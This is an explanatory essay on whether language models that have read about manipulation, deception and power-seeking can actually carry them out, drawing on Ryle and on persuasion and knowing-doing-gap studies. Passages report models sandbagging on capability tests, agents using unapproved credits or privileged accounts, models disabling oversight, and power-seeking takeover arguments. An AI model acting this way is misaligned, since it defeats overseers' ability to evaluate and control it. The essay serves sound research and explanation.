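# Knowing about manipulation and being able to carry it out in language models

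## The dispute and the words it uses

Large language models are programs trained on an enormous body of human writing. They generate text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Their training text includes sales manuals, swindlers' memoirs, spy novels and political history, so it contains many accounts of how people win others over, deceive them, and gain money and power. A current model can write a competent essay on how confidence tricksters work. Researchers disagree about whether this means it could also run a confidence trick.

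Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that AI systems that have learned about manipulation from text will be able to carry it out. He told CBS News, in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), that they would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from all the novels ever written and all the books by Machiavelli. "They'll know how to do it," he said. Sceptics reject the step from learning about manipulation to knowing how to do it. They grant that a model has *textual knowledge* of manipulation, meaning whatever it can state about a strategy because its training text described or showed that strategy. But they hold that this knowledge is *inert*, meaning that the model can produce it on request but it makes no difference to what the model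 can do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to chess, where people may know the rules and still find it very hard to play out a few moves in their heads. Researchers measure the problem in models as the *knowing-doing gap*, the difference between how often a model states the right move and how often it makes that move. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports such a gap in simulated markets and relates it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a game-playing system that wrote down sound strategies and then failed to follow them.

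All this is separate from the older dispute over whether models understand anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that they do in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, an annotated reply to the broadcast. Yet he agrees with Hinton about manipulation. He writes that current systems have no need to understand Machiavelli "if they parrot the right bits of text". That may concede less than it seems to, because the right bits differ from victim to victim and a system has to pick them out in the middle of a conversation, which sceptics doubt it can do.

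### How a model learns about confidence tricks

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for a general reader. Most textual knowledge comes from *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of human text and gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which can be a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so that the word the author actually wrote would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the word one chance in two, and about 4.6 if it gave the word one chance in a hundred. Pretraining repeats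 this over billions or trillions of examples.

A model might have to predict the next sentence in a swindler's memoir, just after the swindler has let his victim win a small bet. It will do better if its weights have captured the pattern that a small win comes before an invitation to stake much more. Hinton made the same point in a later clip reported by the trade publication Storyboard18, saying that models learned manipulative skills "just from trying to predict the next word".

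Pretraining rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, and the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone is manipulated. A model trained on text that describes tricks can most safely be expected to learn to describe them. But adverts, fundraising letters and arguments on internet forums are themselves attempts to persuade, and a model that predicts the next line of a sales pitch has to produce a line of sales pitch. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, note that the training data contain both descriptions and examples of persuasion, with a wider range of instruction on persuasion techniques than any individual person meets.

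Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers, and it learns to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human judgements or from an automatic check on whether code runs or a sum is right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

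Reinforcement learning matters to the dispute because developers can score an output by its effects. A developer could in principle reward a model each time a reader changes their mind, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the model might then find methods its developers could not understand. They list three possible sources of persuasive behaviour in a model: examples in the pretraining text, direct reward, and instructions in the prompt, which the model has learned to follow.

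An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory. Software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, passes its output to a web browser, an email account or a command line and feeds back the result. A plain chatbot that complies with a request for a fraudulent email writes it and stops, whereas an agent could also send the email, read the reply and write a second message in response. Confidence tricks often take days and depend on the victim's replies, so the question about tricksters is largely about agents.

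### Four kinds of conduct

*Persuasion* is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. A friend who talks you out of driving by showing you the train fares has persuaded you. Some writers use the word only for fair means. Jones and Bergen prefer the broader sense, partly because a person or model told to change someone's mind is likely to mix fair and unfair methods, and there may be no clear line between the two. For example, it is hard to say whether a speaker who mentions only the true facts that favour one side is being fair.

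*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by getting around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or inventing a deadline. An online shop does this with a countdown clock that restarts whenever the customer reloads the page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists more everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own judgement.

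Authors disagree about the meaning of manipulation more than about any other term here. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. Bengio and colleagues define it by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. These definitions don't always cover the same cases, since a guilt trip can work even when it is obvious to the target. It is also not clear that manipulators always bypass reasoning. For example, a candidate who scatters biblical phrases through a speech to seem like a fellow believer is relying on voters to draw an inference. *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticizes even the most influential philosophical account, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Experimenters need something they can count, so Akbulut and colleagues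 settle for eight specific tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency.

*Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to reach a goal. A seller who winds back a car's odometer deceives the buyer. Both Jones and Bergen and Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a form of manipulation. The goal is the part of the definition that is hard to apply to language models. Standard definitions of lying require a speaker who disbelieves the statement and intends someone else to believe it, and scholars dispute whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen define *strategic deception* without requiring either. A system deceives strategically if it can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. This excludes hallucinations, which are confident falsehoods that models produce with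 no such pattern, although Jones and Bergen include them under the broader term "deception". A model that invents a court case may well mislead a lawyer, but that is not evidence that the model could keep up a lie.

*Resource acquisition* is gaining money, access, computing power or other means that serve many goals. It can be harmless, as when someone saves part of each month's salary with no particular purchase in mind. Researchers worry about how an agent might acquire resources. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built a set of workplace tasks with tempting shortcuts. In one, an agent can cover a budget shortfall by moving another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, it can meet a deadline by submitting a computing job from a privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Many authors classify such conduct as a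 form of power-seeking.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone instructs or trains it to. *Propensity* is what it tends to do without being asked. An actor who plays Iago convincingly shows a capability, but the audience can't infer from it how he treats his friends. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may show while completing them.

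A study that tells a model to manipulate somebody measures capability, because it supplies the aim and tests only whether the model can achieve it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make the same point about earlier experiments in which models disabled oversight or acquired resources after researchers had prompted or equipped them to. They say the results show that models have these abilities, but not when they would choose to use them. By contrast, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) ask in *Emergent Persuasion* whether models persuade without being prompted to.

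Success under instruction is good evidence of capability, at least in the test setting. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or the researchers may not have found the prompt, tools or extra training that would have brought out its best performance. The search for that best performance is called *elicitation*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that a propensity such as risk aversion can also make one system fail where an equally capable one succeeds. Bengio and colleagues mention a more troubling case, in which models did worse on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It calls for separate tests of propensity to judge how likely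 a capability is to cause harm.

Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" more narrowly, to mean the share of a model's replies that contain manipulative tactics. They compare a model told to use such tactics with one given only a covert goal and told not to deceive the participant. Both prompts give the model someone to persuade, so the comparison shows which methods it uses when given that task, but not whether it would try to persuade anyone unprompted.

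### How to read a persuasion experiment

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments that tend to follow the same design. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first rates their position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they support a public policy. Some are then randomly assigned to chat with a model for at least five exchanges while it argues for one side. The others, the *control group*, instead turn over cards with information on the same subject. Afterwards, everyone rates their position again.

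The control group is needed because answers drift even without a conversation with the model. People think again, forget where they put the slider, or guess what the researchers are hoping for. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in these respects, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what the groups did between the two answers. Suppose the people who talked to the model moved on average from 50 to 62, towards the model's side, while the control group moved from 50 to 53. The effect of the conversation was then 12 minus 3, or 9 *percentage points*. This is an average distance along the scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 9 points further than the control group, or a fifth may have moved 45 points further and the rest no further.

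The meaning of an effect size depends on what the control group receives. In the DeepMind studies, the control group received cards that favored one side, so the model had to be more persuasive than a written case. A 9-point effect over one-sided cards is harder to achieve than a 9-point effect over an unrelated task.

Some studies count people instead of averaging their movements, and report an *odds ratio*. If 40 of every 100 people who talked to the model crossed the midpoint of the scale, the odds of crossing were 40 to 60. If 25 of every 100 in the control group crossed, their odds were 25 to 75. The first odds are twice the second, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Akbulut and colleagues used this measure for acts as well as beliefs, since people give up nothing by moving a slider. Participants could sign a petition, or give part of a bonus ($3 in the American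 version) to a non-profit organisation, both of which they believed were real.

None of these numbers measures how the model influenced participants. A participant may have been swayed by a sound argument or by a false warning, so the DeepMind team call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", even when the model was told to manipulate. Showing that a model manipulated someone also requires evidence from the transcripts.

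### The link to catastrophic risk

The dispute matters most to arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power. These arguments usually rest on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end, as money is in everyday life. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Hinton connects this idea to his point about Machiavelli. MIT Sloan reports him as saying that an AI system will quickly find control to be a very good subgoal, and that it can learn from books how to manipulate people.

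Thorstad thinks the argument infers too quickly that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it. He remarks that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. One could accept his objection, which concerns propensity, and reject the claim that textual knowledge is inert, which concerns capability, or do the reverse.

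Manipulation is part of the argument in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which limits the concern to systems with three properties. First, the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, among which Carlsmith includes social persuasion and manipulation. Second, it makes and executes plans based on a model of the world. Third, that model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power. A system that only writes out a plan because it was prompted to does not qualify.

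A system that plans can choose only among means that it both represents and can carry out. If *R* is the set of means it represents and *E* is the set it can carry out, its real options are the overlap, *R* ∩ *E*. Training on the history of coups and swindles presumably enlarges *R*, at least in the sense that the model can describe more means. The dispute is over whether it also enlarges the overlap. If textual knowledge is inert, meaning that the system can discuss it but not act on it, reading about power-seeking adds nothing to the system's options.

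Even if reading about manipulation doesn't help a model carry it out, the model might gain the ability in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning. If the knowledge does carry over into action, a catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes would still require more than ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, losing control of an AI system also requires that the system have a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Ordinary fraud requires much less, because the fraudster instructing the model supplies the motive.

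## What it would mean for textual knowledge to be inert

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought that most of his colleagues misunderstood the gap between knowing and doing because they treated skill as a matter of knowing the right truths. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player telling a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite any of them on demand, but he may still play badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it.

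Ryle also distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". Suppose someone once memorised a table of road distances and can say how far Oxford is from Henley. If he then learns how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley but cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, he has the distance from Oxford to Henley only in the museum sense. Sceptics mean something close to this when they call a model's knowledge inert, although Ryle goes further and says that such a person no longer knows the distance at all.

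No single performance or explanation settles whether a person has a skill. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) gives the example of a soldier who hits a bull's eye. The hit may be luck, but if he is a good shot, he can get on or near the bull's eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. Ryle would also look at the soldier's past record and the advice he gives the man next to him, so being able to explain a skill is some evidence of having it.

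### The regress argument

Ryle's opponents, whom he calls intellectualists, hold that an action is intelligent because the person first considers a suitable rule and then follows it. His main argument against them goes like this:

1. Suppose that nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering a suitable rule, and considering it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. There are thousands of rules to choose from, and a man who recalls a cooking recipe while someone is drowning in front of him has chosen badly.
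3. To consider the rule intelligently, he would therefore first have to consider a rule about which rule to consider, and before that another.
4. The series never ends, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to a world where nobody has any money, so nobody can get any by borrowing. A similar problem arises when the person applies the rule. A general rule doesn't settle what to do in a particular situation, so a soldier who accepts everything in Clausewitz's book on strategy still has to judge what it requires for his own terrain and troops. If he had a further rule about how to apply the book, he would have to judge how to apply that rule too.

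The argument shows that a stock of statements can't be all there is to a skill, but not that the statements are useless or that someone who has many of them lacks the skill. Ryle says that he could not have learned the breast stroke without understanding his lessons, and that a man who knew little medical science could not be a good surgeon. He also allows that a boy might learn chess without hearing any rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they reject.

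A model in pretraining partly resembles both kinds of learner. It reads all the maxims, as the stupid player does, but it doesn't store them as a list to consult. Training corrects it guess by guess, which is more like how the boy learns at the chessboard, except that the model practises continuing a text instead of playing chess.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Ryle's view prevailed among philosophers for about half a century. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the position he had attacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they claim that a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it, and the person knows that this is a way for them to do it. They argue partly from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where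 to find a newspaper is knowing a fact.

Stanley and Williamson answer the regress by denying that every use of a fact is a further skilled act. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without first deliberately considering it. If facts can guide what people do without their deciding to consult them, the regress stops at the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection, that one version of the regress assumes knowledge of facts is "behaviorally inert" until somebody selects it for use. Some philosophers reject that assumption altogether because they think believing something partly consists in tending to act as though it were true, which would make a wholly inert belief impossible.

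Swimming illustrates the obvious difficulty for this view. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, so he now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink if he tried. Stanley and Williamson reply that he doesn't yet know this fact in the right manner, which they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics find the notion obscure or suspect that it reintroduces knowing how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest steps the machine can execute. On her account, anyone who represents swimming as a combination of steps they can perform is able to swim.

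Noë (2005) replied in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously, and Navarro's (2021) encyclopedia entry, *Knowing how to*, calls it "highly contested". But the dispute over language models doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides agree that the beginner sinks. Ryle would say that he lacks a kind of knowledge distinct from knowledge of facts, and Stanley and Williamson would say that he doesn't know a fact in its practical form. A sceptic about models can use either description. The dispute depends on whether the model's knowledge breaks down into steps that the model can take, and that depends on what sort of steps the task requires.

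### Swimming, chess and lying

Describing swimming is a different activity from swimming, so someone who has never swum could write the best essay on the breaststroke.

Chess is different because a player can make a move by writing it down, as people have done in whole games played by post. A language model that writes a legal move in reply to an opponent has therefore made that move, not just described it. The move may still be terrible, since it's possible to move the pieces without playing well, as Ryle's stupid player does.

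People lie with words, and a model can do the same. If a model is selling a car that was damaged in an accident, and it messages a buyer that the car has never been in one, it has lied, rather than merely described a lie. Persuasion by text is similar. Ryle lists persuading juries alongside cooking omelettes as something people know how to do. He also holds that when a person talks sense aloud, the talking is itself the intelligent act, not a sign of some other act behind it. On this view, a model that writes a persuasive message has already acted.

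The same holds for an agent that runs commands. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) describes computer code as the first medium in which people write down know-how and the machine that reads it carries it out. If an agent writes a command to copy a file, and its scaffolding runs the command, the agent has copied the file.

Sceptics often use the comparison with swimming, but it fails for much of what worries people about manipulation. Still, writing a persuasive message isn't the same as persuading somebody, because a reader can ignore the message, whereas a computer runs any valid command whatever its content. Even a convinced reader may do nothing, just as Ryle says he often persuades himself to smoke less while he is filling his pipe.

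The reply also treats persuasion as a single message. A good offer can fail because it comes a day too early, and in a conversation the other person often answers with something the speaker didn't expect. Ryle observes that someone who argues well has to meet new objections and interpret new evidence, so he can't just repeat old moves. A model may write an excellent opening message and still respond poorly to the answer.

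### Six levels, from describing a strategy to succeeding with it

"Being able to use a strategy" covers several abilities, and sceptics and their opponents often have different ones in mind. It helps to separate six levels:

1. State the strategy in general terms.
2. Recognise it when someone else uses it.
3. Produce an example of it.
4. Fit it to a described case.
5. Carry it out with someone who responds.
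6. Get the result in the open world.

Haggling over a used car is a harmless example. The seller is asking $8,900 but would accept $7,000, and the buyer will pay up to $8,000. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price between $7,000 and $8,000 suits them both. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 8,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 7,000, so they are dividing $1,000. A model haggles on behalf of the buyer, who has told it the limit. An old strategy for buyers is to open low, give a reason for the figure, and make each increase smaller than the last, so that the seller thinks the buyer's limit is near.

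Stating this (level 1) takes one sentence and requires no numbers.

A researcher could test recognition (level 2) by showing the model two records of other people's haggling. In one, the buyer offers $5,000, $5,600, $5,900 and $6,000. In the other, the buyer offers $5,000, $5,300, $5,900 and $6,800. The increases shrink in the first record ($600, $300, $100), which follows the strategy, and grow in the second ($300, $600, $900), which teaches the seller to keep waiting. Ryle would count seeing the difference as a partial exercise of the skill, since he thinks that following a performance draws on the same knowledge as giving one, but requires less of it. He adds that a good drama critic may be a poor actor.

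To give an example (level 3), the model writes a short scene in which a buyer uses the strategy and gets a bargain. This is easier than it looks, because the model also writes the seller's lines and can make him give in at the right point in the story.

At level 4 the model receives the facts of the actual case. Similar cars sell for about $7,200, this one needs tyres that cost $600, and the seller is moving abroad in nine days. A sensible plan is to open at $6,600, the usual price less the tyres, and then raise the offer to $6,900, $7,050 and $7,100. The model should not reveal the $8,000, and it should notice that a seller about to leave the country may value payment tomorrow more than another hundred dollars.

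At level 5, the seller answers that he fitted new tyres last week and has the receipt, so the reason for the opening offer is gone. A model that follows a fixed recipe keeps talking about the tyres, while a *context-sensitive* one, meaning one that adapts to what this person and situation have shown so far, accepts the point and offers $6,900 with payment the next day. The seller mentions another buyer at $7,600, who may or may not exist. He then doesn't write for two days, and the model has to decide whether a reminder would look too eager. Ten messages in, it must still remember what it has already offered. If the seller agrees to $7,100, the buyer has gained $900 of the $1,000 they were dividing. Researchers can test this level by paying people to play sellers and assigning each the lowest price they can accept.

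In the open world (level 6), the seller and the money are real. The seller might sell the car to a neighbour that afternoon, insist on meeting the buyer in person, or agree to $7,100 and never turn up. Even if the purchase goes through at $7,100, the strategy may not have caused it, since this seller might have taken $7,100 from anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar case, in which a woman called Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does get annoyed, but only because she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing. Susie reliably annoys Joe but still doesn't know how to annoy him.

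A comparison group would help here. Suppose that the model haggles with 100 such sellers and completes 60 purchases at an average of $7,200. Another buyer with the same $8,000 limit asks each of 100 sellers for their best price and completes 80 purchases at an average of $7,450. The model pays $250 less per car, but it also loses more sales, and a lost sale gains the buyer nothing. Per attempt, the model gains 0.6 × $800 = $480 and the other buyer gains 0.8 × $550 = $440, so the model's strategy is worth an extra $40 per attempt.

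The claim that writing something can be the same as doing it applies mostly to the step from level 3 to level 5. The sentence "I can offer $6,600, since it needs new tyres" may be a line in a story or a real offer, depending only on whether software sends it to a seller. So the first move at level 5 requires nothing extra of a model, but the second and third have to take account of the replies.

People also don't always climb the levels in order. Ryle mentions a sailor boy who could tie complex knots but not describe how, and plenty of market traders would fail level 1 and do very well at level 5. Still, a person's good explanation is a fair sign of some skill, because people usually acquire the two together. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports that knowing that and knowing how are systematically dissociated in language models, and warns against taking a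 model's fluent explanations as evidence of competence. It adds that this finding doesn't settle the debate that Ryle began. The finding does mean that a test at one level is a poor guide to the others, so researchers have to test the higher levels directly.

### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics rarely set out their argument in full. Put as strongly as possible, it runs as follows:

1. Language models learn descriptions of manipulation, deception and the pursuit of power from text.
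2. Being able to describe a strategy does not show that one can apply it.
3. Carrying out a strategy also requires an *executable plan* (a sequence of steps that the model can take in the actual situation and that together reach the goal), a fit to the particular person, an effect on people who resist, and persistence over time.
4. Nothing in a model's training supplies these.
5. So the model's textual knowledge is inert.

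The blog post *Your AI Knows More Than It Can Do* gives the reasoning behind premises 1 and 4. It argues that text consists almost entirely of facts and descriptions, and that predicting the next word never requires a model to do what the text describes, so training on more text makes the model more fluent about things it still can't do. This is plainly right for swimming, the post's example. The argument is less convincing for persuasion, because the training text also includes actual attempts to persuade. Premise 1 is true, but it leaves out part of what models learn.

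Premise 2 is Ryle's point about the chess player, and it seems safe, but it is a claim about evidence. An essay on confidence tricks doesn't prove that its author could carry one out, though the author may in fact be very good at them.

Few people would disagree with premise 3, but sceptics differ over which of its requirements models are least likely to meet. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati concentrates on executable plans. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more relevant to the requirement of fit to the person. It argues that a bare model, which only continues sequences of words, has no understanding of what its users want to know or of how its answer will affect their beliefs. But a system might adjust to people successfully without such understanding. The argument is also about the bare model, while much of the present dispute concerns models that have had further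 training and run as agents.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Without it, the first three premises show only that nobody should infer the ability from the description, not that models lack the ability. Premise 4 is also the most open to challenge, because it requires that *nothing* in training supplies what is missing, and training includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Establishing this requires testing whether models make workable plans, adjust to people, sway those who resist, and keep going.

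Even if premise 4 is true, the premises could show at most that textual knowledge is insufficient, not that it is inert. Medical science is insufficient for surgery, as Ryle says, but it isn't inert, because a surgeon with both the science and practice is better than one with only practice. Textual knowledge of manipulation might likewise be useless alone but make a model much more capable once something else supplies the missing parts.

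### Three strengths of the conclusion

Sceptics who call textual knowledge inert may therefore mean claims of quite different strength, and different observations would refute them.

The strongest claim is that textual knowledge makes no difference to what a model can do, whatever developers add to it. Researchers could test this by inventing a haggling strategy that appears nowhere in the training text. They would give one copy of a model a description of the strategy, give another copy an equally long text about something else, and have both haggle with the same sellers. If the first copy gets better prices, over enough sellers to rule out luck, the description has changed what the model can do and the claim is false. Putting the description in one copy's training text instead of its prompt would be closer to what Hinton has in mind when he talks about novels and Machiavelli.

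**Usable only with something added.** A more moderate sceptic accepts that a model can act on its textual knowledge, but only with help. The claim has more content if the model needs practice on the task, a set of worked examples, or a separate program to do the planning than if it only lacks the means to act. A chatbot with no email account can't write to a seller, but giving it an account doesn't give it a skill, just as many philosophers would say that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. A model would refute the claim by succeeding at level 5 with only a plain instruction, its ordinary tools and the conversation itself. Sceptics would have to say in advance what counts as help, because every chatbot has had some training after pretraining, and if that counts, no chatbot could refute the claim.

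This claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone who wants to commit fraud can supply the addition if it is just a few paragraphs of instructions.

The weakest claim is that models can act on what they know, but less well than they can describe it. Suppose researchers stop a negotiation at 200 different points and offer the model four possible moves each time. When asked which move is best, the model picks the right one 180 times (90%). When it is negotiating itself, it makes the right move 130 times (65%). This knowing-doing gap of 25 points is what the weakest claim predicts. The result also counts against the strongest claim, because a model choosing at random would make the right move only 25% of the time, so this model has some ability, wherever it came from. To refute the claim that models lag, researchers would have to test both abilities on the same situations and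 find no gap, or a gap in the other direction. They would have to do this separately for each kind of task, since a model with no gap in haggling may still be much better at describing a long deception than at keeping one up.

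## Explaining an idea and failing to apply it

The best general evidence for the sceptics comes from tests in which a model explains an idea correctly and then fails to apply it. In one test, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it seemed to recognise the failure when asked about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the same name.

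A correct definition is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same fault, so a single question can reveal the mistake. Exams for people rely on this link between how someone explains a concept and how they use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would. If so, a good exam result is a much weaker guarantee that the model understands the concept.

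Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it), and their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models also had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, write new examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting. For the biases, the examples to judge came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers.

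The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the rate for classification to make 1 the score for guessing. The average classification rate was 0.55, meaning that the models were wrong 27.5% of the time. The rates for generating and editing, which are not doubled, were both 0.40, so the models failed at those tasks 40% of the time.

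These are poor results for models that had just given the right definition, but they don't show that the models couldn't use the definition at all. The models classified much better than chance, and a valid game-theory example is hard to construct by luck.

Mancoridis and colleagues give no human score on the same questions, so it is also unclear how much of the 27.5% is peculiar to models. They point to individual failures that nobody who understood the concept would make, but plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still misjudge whether a stranger's post shows it.

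The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the one trained to reason step by step, did a little better than average at classifying (0.47) and worse than average at editing (0.52). Reasoning models did better on another test, in which a model wrote an example and then judged in a separate query whether the example fitted. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as guessing would produce, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when each model graded its own answers to questions it had written. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the leading models of late 2026.

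### Calculating the right button and pressing another

The potemkin tests compare one answer with another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer with an action, using a game called a multi-armed bandit. The player faces a row of buttons, each paying a random amount around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Pressing the best button found so far earns money now, but a less familiar one may turn out to pay more.

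A standard solution is the *upper-confidence-bound* algorithm, which gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = *m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *m* is the button's average payout so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a button with few presses and shrinks as the player learns more about it.

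Suppose the player has pressed three buttons 20 times in all.

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

Red has given the best rewards, but the algorithm presses green because two presses give very little information about it. If green keeps giving 0.30, its bonus shrinks and blue overtakes it after three more presses. An unpressed button has *n* = 0 and an infinite bonus, so the algorithm tries every button once first.

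Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, play 64 of these games. At each step they asked it to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) In one recorded answer, the model had so far pressed only blue and green. It gave the untried buttons an infinite score and wrote that they were a high priority. It then wrote that green had the highest score, at 1.47, and pressed green.

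This is about as clean a knowing-doing gap as anyone has measured, but it consists largely of a single mistake, failing to try something new. The best button tried so far can differ from the best button overall only while some button remains untried, so every press in the 58% was a mistake of this kind.

Fairly small changes to the set-up reduce that mistake. With ten buttons named after colours, the model tried about 65% of them in 50 presses. When the buttons had numbers instead, it tried almost 90%. When Schmied and colleagues made it try everything once at the start, it came close to matching the algorithm. The model could evidently choose well once it had the information, but it didn't gather it unprompted, despite having written that it should. Gathering that information is arguably a large part of the skill.

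Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller Gemma2 models on the game's payouts, which brought both models' winnings closer to those of ideal play. The models still explored too little, although an extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, training raised the smallest model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. The researchers also trained a model on worked examples of the algorithm, and it then played about as well as the algorithm. These results suggest that training can reduce the gap in bandits, though the 87% and 21% figures came from the largest model, which the researchers did not train in this way.

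### Information inside the model

A model's written calculation is only one sign of what it knows. Several studies from 2026 also use *probes*, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to the numbers a model produces internally as it works. If a probe can predict an opponent's habits, for example, in games the probe has not seen, then the model's internal state contains information about those habits, though the model may not use it.

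Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers used a probe to extract each model's estimate of those probabilities and calculated the best reply to it. In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random play to perfect play. The models would also have played better if they had acted on the estimates they stated when asked.

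The models failed partly because they were biased towards the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but were much less reliable when it was labelled B. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt, an obvious form of elicitation, weakened this bias but did not consistently raise the models' earnings. However, the standard prompt required the models to reply with only a single letter, so they had no invitation to work out the answer in writing. Sobotka and colleagues also tested newer commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

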